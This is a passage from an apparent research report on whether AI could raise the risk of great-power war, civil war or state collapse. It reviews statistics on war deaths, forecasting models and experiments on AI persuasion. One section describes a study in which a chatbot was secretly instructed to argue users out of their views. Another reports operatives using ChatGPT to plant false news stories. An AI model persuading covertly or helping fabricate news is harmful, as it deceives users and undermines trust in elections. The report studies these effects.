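The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known defender of the opposite view, argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds, including war, has really declined. People who agree with him about war point to trade, democracy, international institutions and nuclear deterrence, but none of these is conclusive. Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving a pair of countries from low to high economic interdependence cuts the risk of a deadly dispute by 32%, which is too little to explain the Long Peace alone. Democracies rarely fight each other, but that doesn't explain why they avoided war with the Soviet Union, which wasn't a democracy. Nuclear deterrence is probably the best explanation, although India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons.

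Some statisticians also see a change in the numbers. Nils Lid Hjort, a panelist at Clauset's January 2018 lecture in Oslo, replied in a University of Oslo blog post using the same 95 wars. He searched for the date that best divides the 51 largest wars into two different groups, and found February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. The exponent is 1.45 for the 37 wars before that date and 1.93 for the 14 after it. Under the formula above, a war with at least 7,061 battle deaths has a 3% chance of matching the Second World War with the first exponent, and less than a 0.1% chance with the second.

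Hjort reports that a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.7% of the time. But that calculation assumes 1965 was picked in advance, whereas Hjort chose it because the difference was clearest there. The post includes two further tests that don't fix a date. One gave no significant evidence of a change, and the other fell just short of significance, at 6%. Fourteen wars are also too few to estimate the exponent precisely. They are compatible with any value from about 1.5 to 2.5, and at the lower end the chance of matching the Second World War is back up to 2%.

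Later studies also found a change but dated it differently. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes and found that 1950 was the most likely turning point. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used different methods and found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. In slides for a University of Oslo talk, Hjort extended the data to 97 wars up to 2023 and found that the larger wars had changed significantly in size but the typical war had not. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to date the change more precisely by adding counts of how often certain words appear in print. This method works only if language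 and war changed at the same moment, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure battle deaths in absolute numbers or as a share of world population. Hjort finds a clear decline in the share. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. The share is the right measure for a person's risk of dying in a war, while the absolute number is the right one for the probability that a war kills 10 million people.

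The data may also hide a decline in war. For years before 1920, the Correlates of War dataset counts a country as a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with Britain and France. Its list for 1816 has 23 states, nearly all European, while a dataset with looser rules has about 135. Comparing the 19th and 20th centuries therefore largely means comparing Europe in an unusually calm century with the whole world in the next one.

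The evidence does not settle whether the risk of war has fallen since 1945. Clauset accepts that it may have, but argues that a dramatic fall would have shown up by now.

### Wars larger than any on record

The world wars each killed more than 10 million people, so an estimate of the chance of a war that deadly stays within the range of past experience. For anything much worse than the Second World War, the analyst has to extend the curve beyond the data, where the power law soon gives absurd answers. With an exponent of 1.53, about one in 26 wars that reach the Second World War's battle deaths would go on to kill 8 billion people in battle, which is nearly everyone alive. The curve also has no upper limit, and with any exponent below 2, the average size of a war is infinite.

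Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by treating the power law as a pattern that holds over only part of the range of war deaths, which has an upper limit because a war can't kill more people than exist. The killing probably slows long before that limit, because armies run out of recruits and supplies and many people live far from any likely front, but nobody knows where the slowing begins. Hjort tested a curve that can bend downwards at the top and found a bend so slight that it might be due to chance. By a rough calculation, a bend of that size would lower the probability of a war on the scale of the Second World War by a third to a half, and the probability of one that killed 8 billion people by a factor of eight to twenty. Ninety-five wars are too few to tell whether the bend is real, so estimates of the risk of extinction from war depend heavily on an assumption that can't be tested with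 this data.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, tracked yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. A conflict was about as likely to become ten or even 100 times deadlier in the next year as to become that much less deadly. Civil wars tended to calm down once they grew very large, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states. This supports taking seriously the risk of wars as large as the world wars. It is weaker evidence about larger wars, since it rests on 18 interstate wars that lasted more than a year, none of which came near the size of the world wars.

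### Estimates for this century

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, a forum post by Stephen Clare under the name poppinfresh (2022), estimates a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War by then. Clare counts the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers. Clare, who had earlier studied great-power conflict at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, reached these judgements after reading several book-length reviews of the research and speaking to about 20 experts, and used them in a model of how war could lead to existential catastrophe. Clare was unsure which interpretation of the Long Peace was right and gave each a probability of at least 30%.

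A companion calculation by Clare combines the two readings. It assumes that great-power war has a 2% chance each year if nothing has changed, and a 0.4% chance if the peace is durable. Clare initially gave more weight to constant risk, then adjusted the weights to account for 77 years of peace.

| Step | Constant risk | Durable peace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of great-power war each year | 2% | 0.4% |
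| Belief before counting the years of peace | 65% | 35% |
| Chance of 77 peaceful years | 21% | 73% |
| Belief afterwards | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of war in the next 77 years | 79% | 27% |

Weighting the last row by the beliefs above it gives 45%, compared with Clare's 35%. Starting with 40% on constant risk gives 35%, and starting with 80% gives 55%. For very large wars, Clare combined the historical rate of about one new war every two years with Braumoeller's estimates of how often wars escalate, then lowered the rate to allow for a durable peace. This gave about an 8% chance of a war with twice the battle deaths of the Second World War. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety reviewed the figures and estimated a 23.5% chance of direct great-power conflict, but a 25% chance of a war as bad as the Second World War. They weren't sure whether the second question covered only wars between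 great powers, so the two estimates may cover different kinds of war.

The dispute over the Long Peace also affects estimates of how much risk AI could add. Over the 25 years of the earlier example, a 2% annual chance gives p₀ of about 40%, and a 0.4% annual chance gives about 10%. If AI raised the annual chance by 30%, it would add about eight or nine percentage points to p₀ in the first case and about three in the second.

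Recent years have been much more violent than an optimist would expect from the period Clauset studied. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), eight of these were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts passed 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) uses data from the same programme but gives a total of more than 255,000. Even the higher figure is about a fortieth of the death toll that would count as a catastrophe, and none of the interstate conflicts that Uppsala University names was between two great powers.

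Forecasters expect worse. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 3,300 people have answered *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, and in September 2026 their combined forecast was 22%. The question requires at least 10 million deaths, according to a copy of its terms on Mantic, so it matches the threshold used here. It implies a hazard of about 1.1% a year. But it isn't a baseline without AI, since the reasons listed on the page for expecting war include the arrival of human-level AI. For a war between the United States and Russia before 2050, 406 forecasters on the same site gave 10% in October 2025, in answer to Stevens (2021), *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*

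Surveys of experts produce more alarming numbers, but they are easy to misread. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists about the next decade, and more than 40% expected a world war between great powers. That figure is the share of respondents who expected war, which is different from the probability they would give it. If everyone who said yes thought war more likely than not, and everyone else thought it less likely than not, the group's average probability could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The same problem applies to a United Nations survey of 1,300 people, in which 36% expected large-scale war within a year and 76% within seven (Xinhua, *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk*, 2026).

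### How long a doubling would take to notice

A historian counting large wars in 2051 could easily be wrong about whether AI had made them more frequent. Suppose AI doubles the rate from today, from the postwar average of one every 12.8 years to one every 6.4. The expected number over 25 years would rise from about two to about four. But there would be a 13% chance of four or more even if AI had no effect, and a 25% chance of two or fewer if the rate had doubled.

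A reasonable test of whether the rate of war has doubled should raise a false alarm no more than about 5% of the time and detect a real doubling about 80% of the time. If wars occur independently, this test takes about 8.5 times the average gap between wars at the old rate. Over that period, about 8.5 wars would be expected if the rate had not changed and about 17 if it had doubled. The chance of 14 or more wars would be about 5% at the old rate and about 80% at the doubled rate.

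| Kind of war | Average gap at the old rate | Time needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Any interstate war | 1.91 years | 16 years |
| Large war, at the 1823–2003 rate | 7.5 years | 64 years |
| Large war, at the postwar rate | 12.8 years | 109 years |
| Great-power war | 50 years | 425 years |

These times are optimistic because the test assumes that we know the old rate exactly and that it doubles overnight. Counting wars of any size looks more practical, at 16 years, but it helps only if AI makes small and large wars more frequent in the same proportion. A count of wars would also miss AI's effect if AI made wars deadlier without causing more of them.

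Detecting a rise in conflict would not show what caused it. Conflicts between states rose from two to eight between 2023 and 2025, while armies were quickly adopting AI, but the counts can't show whether AI contributed.

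## Forecasting civil war, coups and state collapse

Governments break down far more often than great powers go to war, so analysts have more cases to learn from. State breakdown here means civil war, a coup, the collapse of central authority or an abrupt change of regime. The best-known model for forecasting it comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of scholars. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues built the model from records of every country with more than 500,000 people between 1955 and 2003 (*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, 2010).

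### The Task Force model

The model forecasts the onset of an episode of instability. A civil war counts if fighting that involves the state kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year, and its onset is the first year with 100 deaths. An adverse regime change is a sudden loss of authority by central institutions, or their replacement by a more radical or undemocratic regime. Most of these are falls of six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Others are collapses like Somalia's in the early 1990s, revolutions like Iran's in 1979, and contested break-ups like the Soviet Union's in 1991. Genocides and political mass killings also count, but all except one began during another kind of instability.

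Coups are not a separate category. A bloodless coup against a democracy counts as an adverse regime change, but a coup that replaces one dictator with another usually doesn't, because the Polity score hardly changes. Failed coups don't count either. The model therefore forecasts coups that end democracies, but not all the coups that might worry an analyst.

Goldstone and colleagues merged events in the same country that overlapped or came less than five years apart. This left 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of 1.9%. Because onsets are rare, they used a method from medical research on rare diseases and compared each country that broke down with similar countries that stayed stable. If an African country broke down in 1969, for example, they randomly chose three others in the region that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared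 all four using data from 1967. The two-year gap is the model's lead time. They had usable data for 117 onsets, which they matched with 351 stable cases.

Four predictors were enough: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The table gives the odds ratio for each, which is the odds of an onset where the condition holds divided by the odds where it doesn't. The ratios for regime types compare each type with full autocracy, and the ratio for infant mortality compares countries at the 75th percentile with those at the 25th.

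| Predictor | Any onset | Civil war | Adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 | 28.5 | 157 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.2 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* | 1.7* | 3.5* |
| High infant mortality | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | 22.0 | 16.7 | 1.1* |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.6* |

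\* Not statistically significant.

Factionalism means polarised, winner-take-all competition between blocs that refuse to compromise, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coding of factionalism already includes low-level violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. To check, Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type barely changed.

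The threshold for turning risk scores into yes-or-no forecasts was set so that the model was about equally accurate for onsets and stable cases. It classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of stable cases correctly. For adverse regime changes alone, both figures were 87.8%, so these changes were easier to forecast than civil wars. Overall accuracy fell only to 75% when forecasts were made four years ahead. Adding dozens of other variables, including economic growth, inequality and ethnic diversity, did not usefully improve the forecasts, and neural networks did not do substantially better.

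### Why most warnings are false alarms

When onsets are rare, far fewer than 80% of the warnings from a model with 80% accuracy come true. Suppose 2% of 1,000 country-years have an onset, and the model is right 80% of the time about both onsets and non-onsets. It would correctly warn of 16 of the 20 onsets, but it would also give 196 false alarms among the other 980 country-years, so only about 8% of its 212 warnings would come true.

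| | Breaks down | Stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

With a 20% error rate, the model correctly flags 16 of the 20 cases that break down but wrongly flags 196 of the 980 stable ones. So only 16 of its 212 warnings, or about 7.5%, are correct. The model would have to be right 98% of the time for half its warnings to be correct. A forecaster who never predicted a breakdown would also be right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events.

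The warnings are still informative. A flag raises a country's estimated risk from 2% to 7.5%, while the absence of one lowers it to 0.5%. That would help someone decide where to send diplomats, but it would be a serious mistake to assume that a flagged country will probably collapse.

Results from real data are almost the same. Goldstone and colleagues re-estimated the model for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data, and flagged the riskiest fifth of countries. The flagged group included 18 of the 21 onsets but also 233 country-years that stayed stable, so 7.2% of the warnings were correct. The riskiest tenth had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11%. The equivalent figure in the matched sample was 87%, but a quarter of that sample's cases were onsets, compared with fewer than 2% worldwide.

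Some apparent false alarms are countries that break down later than forecast. A country that faced an 11% risk every year would have a 44% chance of breaking down within five years and a 69% chance within ten. Goldstone and colleagues estimated similar chances for countries entering the riskiest tenth, almost half within five years and nearly 70% within ten.

The 1995–2004 test was somewhat generous, because the four predictors had been chosen using data up to 2003. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and that the Arab uprisings only partly explained the decline. It concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

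### VIEWS and forecasts of deaths

The Task Force model forecasts whether a country will break down in a given year, but not how many people will die. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts deaths in armed conflicts that involve at least one state. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run it. Each month, PRIO publishes new forecasts for up to three years ahead. They cover countries worldwide and, for Africa and the Middle East, squares about 55 kilometres across.

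The forecasts draw on records of past violence and on slower-moving data about politics, health and employment, according to PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026). VIEWS combines several models because they tend to make different mistakes. In an earlier competition, PRIO found that pooling the entries gave a significantly better forecast than the average entry, though not necessarily better than the best one. The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but PRIO rarely learns how they use them.

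VIEWS's researchers have been moving from forecasting a single number of deaths to forecasting a probability distribution. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, explain why with two forecasts. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, and the other gives a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of one. Both averages are low, at 1.2 and 0.6 deaths, but only the first forecast shows a possible massacre. The difference matters because 87% of country-months have no deaths, and nearly all the harm comes from the other 13%.

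The challenge attracted 24 entries from 13 teams. They forecast deaths for 2018 to 2023, using only data from before each year, and then for July 2024 to June 2025, which was still in the future when they submitted their entries. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

score = sum over every number of deaths x of (F(x) − O(x))²

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer. O(x) is 0 if x is below the actual death toll and 1 otherwise. Suppose one forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while a more pessimistic one gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, the first scores 0.1² × 101, or about 1. If 101 people die, it scores about 82. The pessimistic forecast scores 30 in both cases, so it has the better (lower) average if the two outcomes are equally common. But if nobody dies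 in 87% of months and 101 people die in the rest, the first forecast averages about 12 and ranks well ahead, even though it is badly wrong in the months that matter most.

Hegre and colleagues also scored some very simple forecasts for the teams to beat.

| Simple forecast for each country | Average score, 2018–2023 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| Same as the last known month | 158.2 | 679.0 |
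| Any of the country's last 12 known months, equally likely | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 | 52.7 |

A forecast of no deaths is wrong by exactly the number of people who die, so its 2023 score of about 54 is the average number of people killed in conflicts per country-month. Repeating the death toll from the last known month scored 679, so most of that error must come from predicting deaths that didn't happen.

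The best of the four, which the organisers call Conflictology, treats the past year as a guide to the next. In February 2025, with part of the forecasting period still to run, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the challenge for both countries and the smaller squares, ahead of teams using transformers, random forests and topics extracted from the news. The lead was provisional, and the closest rival at the country level was not far behind. But most models in the earlier competition also lost to a forecast that nothing would change, and even sophisticated ones failed to predict wars in places that had been peaceful.

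These models are much better at predicting that a violent country will stay violent than at predicting a new war. They also deal with death tolls far below those of a catastrophe. One of the challenge's secondary scores puts every month with more than 1,000 deaths in a single category, so it doesn't reward distinguishing a war that kills 2,000 people a month from one that kills 200,000.

### Language models as forecasters

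Language models might do better, since they can draw on history, news and expert analysis that is hard to put into a spreadsheet. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two of them could predict if deaths in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. Deaths did so in 132 of the 660 test cases. Nemkova compared the models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula whose inputs were 11 facts about recent violence, without the country's identity. The F1 score (higher is better) combines the share of warnings that come true with the share of escalations that get a warning.

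| Forecaster | F1 | F1 with recent event counts added |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 |
| Always predict escalation | 0.333 | – |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage for their level of violence, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in each of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types rather than forecasting.

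That describes these results fairly, but the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. In the main test they received only a country's name and a date, while the regression had detailed recent data. When Nemkova also gave them data, they got only a three-month trend in the number of violent events, with no death tolls. Neither model could search for news, and both date from 2024.

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4, which forecast monthly deaths in five countries with and without retrieved information. The information cut its average error from 218 deaths to 94 for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran. For Ethiopia the error stayed at 447, and for Somalia it rose from 326 to 363. In both studies, extra information helped most in countries that international media follow closely.

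Newer systems are much better at forecasting in general. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions that includes some about political violence. Answers are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.096 in 2024, the general public 0.121, and the best language model 0.136, or 0.122 if it could see the crowd's forecast. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system built on language models whose accuracy was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

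But matching superforecasters on mixed questions doesn't show that a system can predict a coup. Someone who gave every country a 2% chance of breakdown every year would have a Brier score of about 0.02, much better than the superforecasters' 0.096, without knowing anything about individual countries. A useful test would compare systems on forecasting onsets alone, with the Task Force model or Conflictology as the baseline to beat.

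A language model can also improve forecasts that are more accurate than its own. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, used 4,974 questions, a few of them about conflict, that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of four language models had an error 25% higher than these existing forecasts, but combining the language models' answers with the existing forecasts reduced the error of those forecasts by 3.4%. The improvement was larger where few people had taken part in the market or crowd. Language models may therefore be useful for conflicts that few forecasters follow, although Nemkova's models did worst on those conflicts.

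### Why the models cannot yet isolate AI's effect

None of the Task Force's four predictors measures AI, nor does any input that PRIO lists for VIEWS, so an analyst can't take AI out of either model and see how far the forecast falls. VIEWS doesn't provide a baseline without AI either, because if AI has already made a conflict deadlier, the extra deaths are in the recent history VIEWS uses to forecast the next months.

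The Task Force's design would miss much of AI's effect even if someone added a variable for it. It compares each country that broke down with stable countries in the same region and year, so it would detect only the part of AI's effect that varied from country to country. If a new AI model reached every country in a region at once and raised the risk equally in all of them, the comparison would show no difference.

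The model's forecasts also depend mostly on slow-moving conditions. Infant mortality and political institutions usually change over years or decades, while a new AI system can spread in months. AI might still affect the predictors, for instance by making politics more factional, but the odds ratios don't measure how much risk that would add, because they, like conditional forecasts, aren't causal effects. The odds of an onset are about six times as high (36.9 / 6.2) in a partial democracy with factionalism as in an otherwise similar one without it, so if the risk without factionalism is 2%, the risk with it is about 11%. If a deeper crisis caused both the factionalism and the breakdown, AI that stirred up factional politics would add much less than those nine percentage points.

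The data also include few episodes from the countries whose collapse might matter most. Of the Task Force's 141 episodes, eight began in states that had already built or tested nuclear weapons: China in 1966 and 1988, the United Kingdom in 1971, India in 1983, South Africa in 1984, Israel in 1987, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Russia in 1994. The British and Israeli cases, the only two in wealthy countries, were ethnic conflicts that never came close to bringing down the government. Of these states, only the Soviet Union broke up. The model would give a rich nuclear-armed democracy a very low risk, but the data contain almost no cases that could show whether that risk is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

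An increase in breakdowns can be detected sooner than an increase in large wars. At the Task Force's average of 2.9 new episodes a year, the test that takes 109 years to detect a doubling in large wars would take about three years to detect a doubling in breakdowns. Detecting a 20% increase, which seems a more plausible size for AI's effect, would take nearly 60 years.

A usable AI variable would have to measure how much AI each country uses, and for what, every year or preferably every month. Propaganda, surveillance, weapons and workplace automation would need separate measures, because surveillance might prevent a coup while automation might provoke unrest. The records would have to cover stable countries as well as troubled ones, and researchers could not compile them after a collapse from investigations into AI's role. They would also have to cover places the press neglects. Nemkova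 counted 0.29 English-language articles per violent event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel, so a measure based on news reports would miss much of the AI use in Myanmar's war.

Even good records would give imprecise answers at first. The odds ratio of 22 for conflict in four or more neighbours is based on 11 onsets, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 142. At 2.9 onsets a year, recording 11 would take about four years worldwide, and longer in countries that use a particular kind of AI heavily. VIEWS's monthly data on small areas contain many more observations. The most informative cases would be places that AI reached at different times for reasons unrelated to politics, for example because a translation or video tool supported one local language a year before another. Researchers could then compare violence in neighbouring districts before and after each launch.

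## How AI could make domestic breakdown more or less likely

Because no model of state breakdown includes a measure of AI, analysts have to start with studies of narrower effects, such as how far a chatbot shifts people's opinions or whether facial recognition reduces protest. These effects are early steps towards a civil war or a coup, and there is far less data on the later steps. The effects can also work against each other, since the same technology can help people organise a protest and help the police stop it.

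### Job loss and unrest

AI could cause unrest by replacing workers, or by letting companies stop hiring them. Some of the people who lose out blame the government, and they protest or vote for parties that want to get rid of the existing order. If enough people do this, politics may split into blocs that refuse to compromise. Partial democracies with that kind of factionalism have by far the highest odds of breakdown in the Task Force model.

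*What is Work For?* (2026) examines the middle of this chain with survey data, mainly from the United Kingdom. It groups workers by what they value in work and compares their political attitudes with how strongly they believe that AI threatens their own jobs over the next ten years. Among workers who value community, a belief stronger by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) went with support for redistribution that was 0.12 standard deviations higher. That difference would move a worker from the middle of the range past about 5% of the others. Workers who care most about status also favoured redistribution more if they expected AI to take their jobs.

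A government can meet a demand for redistribution with taxes and benefits, so such a demand need not threaten the state. But the study also discusses an idea from earlier research that automation pushes workers towards populists because they lose status, which payments from the state may not restore. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), on the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites similar research on whether the "losers of automation" are a source of votes for the radical right.

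Surveys of people who fear losing their jobs to AI can't show what real job losses would do. People who already distrust the government may also be more likely to expect AI to replace them, in which case the fear didn't change their politics. And voting for a populist party is a normal part of democracy, which would lead to breakdown only if the party dismantled the institutions that let it win or its opponents resisted it by force.

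The Task Force's results give some reason to doubt that hardship alone brings governments down, since adding economic growth and inequality to the model did not usefully improve its forecasts. But its data end in 2003, long before AI could do much office work. The loss of office jobs might hit educated people in capital cities, where protest is hardest for a government to ignore.

AI might also reduce the risk of breakdown by making poor countries richer and their hospitals better. High infant mortality predicts breakdown in the Task Force model, partly because it is a good indicator of general poverty and poor government.

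### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Persuasion could lead to breakdown by changing what people believe about their opponents, or about whether an election was fair. If enough people changed their minds, parties would follow them, and eventually one side might refuse to accept defeat. Researchers know a lot about the first step, changing people's beliefs.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid nearly 77,000 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.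 Giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point, which offers little support for the worry about messages tailored to each voter's psychology.

About 40% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested newer models against skilled people. Its 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the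 group.

Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The result is therefore weaker evidence of AI's cleverness, but it still matters in practice because a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbots down.

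*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

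For unrest, the effect on supporters may matter more. A riot or an insurgency needs only a minority willing to act, and these experiments suggest that AI is good at turning sympathy into action. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, whereas joining a riot can mean prison or death, so AI that raises signatures by 20 points might have almost no effect on violence.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

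All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and image tools, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

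| | Eight weeks of secret persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support, as if in a referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark in a chat about household budgets is apparently much less persuasive than a debate.

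Users given the secretly persuasive version were also somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would presumably lose more of them.

The experiment probably overstates some dangers and understates others. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so changing minds about abortion or a presidential candidate would be harder for a chatbot. But they only changed the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to persuade. People may also begin to discuss politics with chatbots more often. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting.

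Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the US midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Some were crude inventions, such as one that showed a Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, laughing at cards with the words "Death to America" (Xinhua, 2026, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*).

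The Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents imitated most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). This is good evidence that the advertisements didn't outweigh everything else that influenced voters. It doesn't show that they had no effect, because the Republicans might have lost by more without them, and candidates who are already behind may be the most willing to use fakes.

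Several writers have concluded that the danger from AI persuasion is overstated. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the hard part of persuading people is getting their attention, and that AI does little to help with this. He reports an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, a campaign with $100 million would persuade between 1.3 and 2.1 million people using a language model, instead of one million. The difference could decide a close election, but it would extend a power campaigns already have rather than create a new one.

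Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's influence should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use systems that beat expert persuaders in experiments, but he finds no evidence of it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't persuade better than professionals outside the lab, but warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

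This case is convincing for voting and policy opinions in a rich democracy, but weaker for secret operations, which succeed partly by staying hidden. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 false stories with real news outlets. OpenAI caught them, but nobody knows how many readers believed the stories or how many similar operations went unnoticed.

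False content could also do damage even if it doesn't persuade anyone of a specific claim. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry voters will begin to doubt what is real. The losers of an election usually accept the result because they trust the count. If a fake video of officials destroying ballots looks the same as a real one, a defeated leader can present the fake as proof of fraud and dismiss real recordings of an honest count as AI-generated.

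AI can also weaken false beliefs. In nine experiments covered by a review that Velez and colleagues cite, people's belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations after they discussed the theories with AI. When Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested chatbots on false claims about elections, the chatbots consistently rejected the claims. But most of the chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made.

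*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had asked chatbots about the election.

The experiments measured votes, petition signatures, small donations and opinions on policy. A country can disagree bitterly about basic income without coming close to civil war. Breakdown would become more likely if AI made fewer people willing to accept defeat or more people approve of violence. A study of those effects in a divided country with weak courts would be more useful for estimating this risk than another large experiment on policy opinions in Britain or the United States.

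### Surveillance and repression

AI may make some governments more secure by helping them prevent protest. If cameras can identify everyone at a demonstration, people who might have joined stay at home, the organisers fail to gather a crowd, and others conclude that opposition is hopeless.

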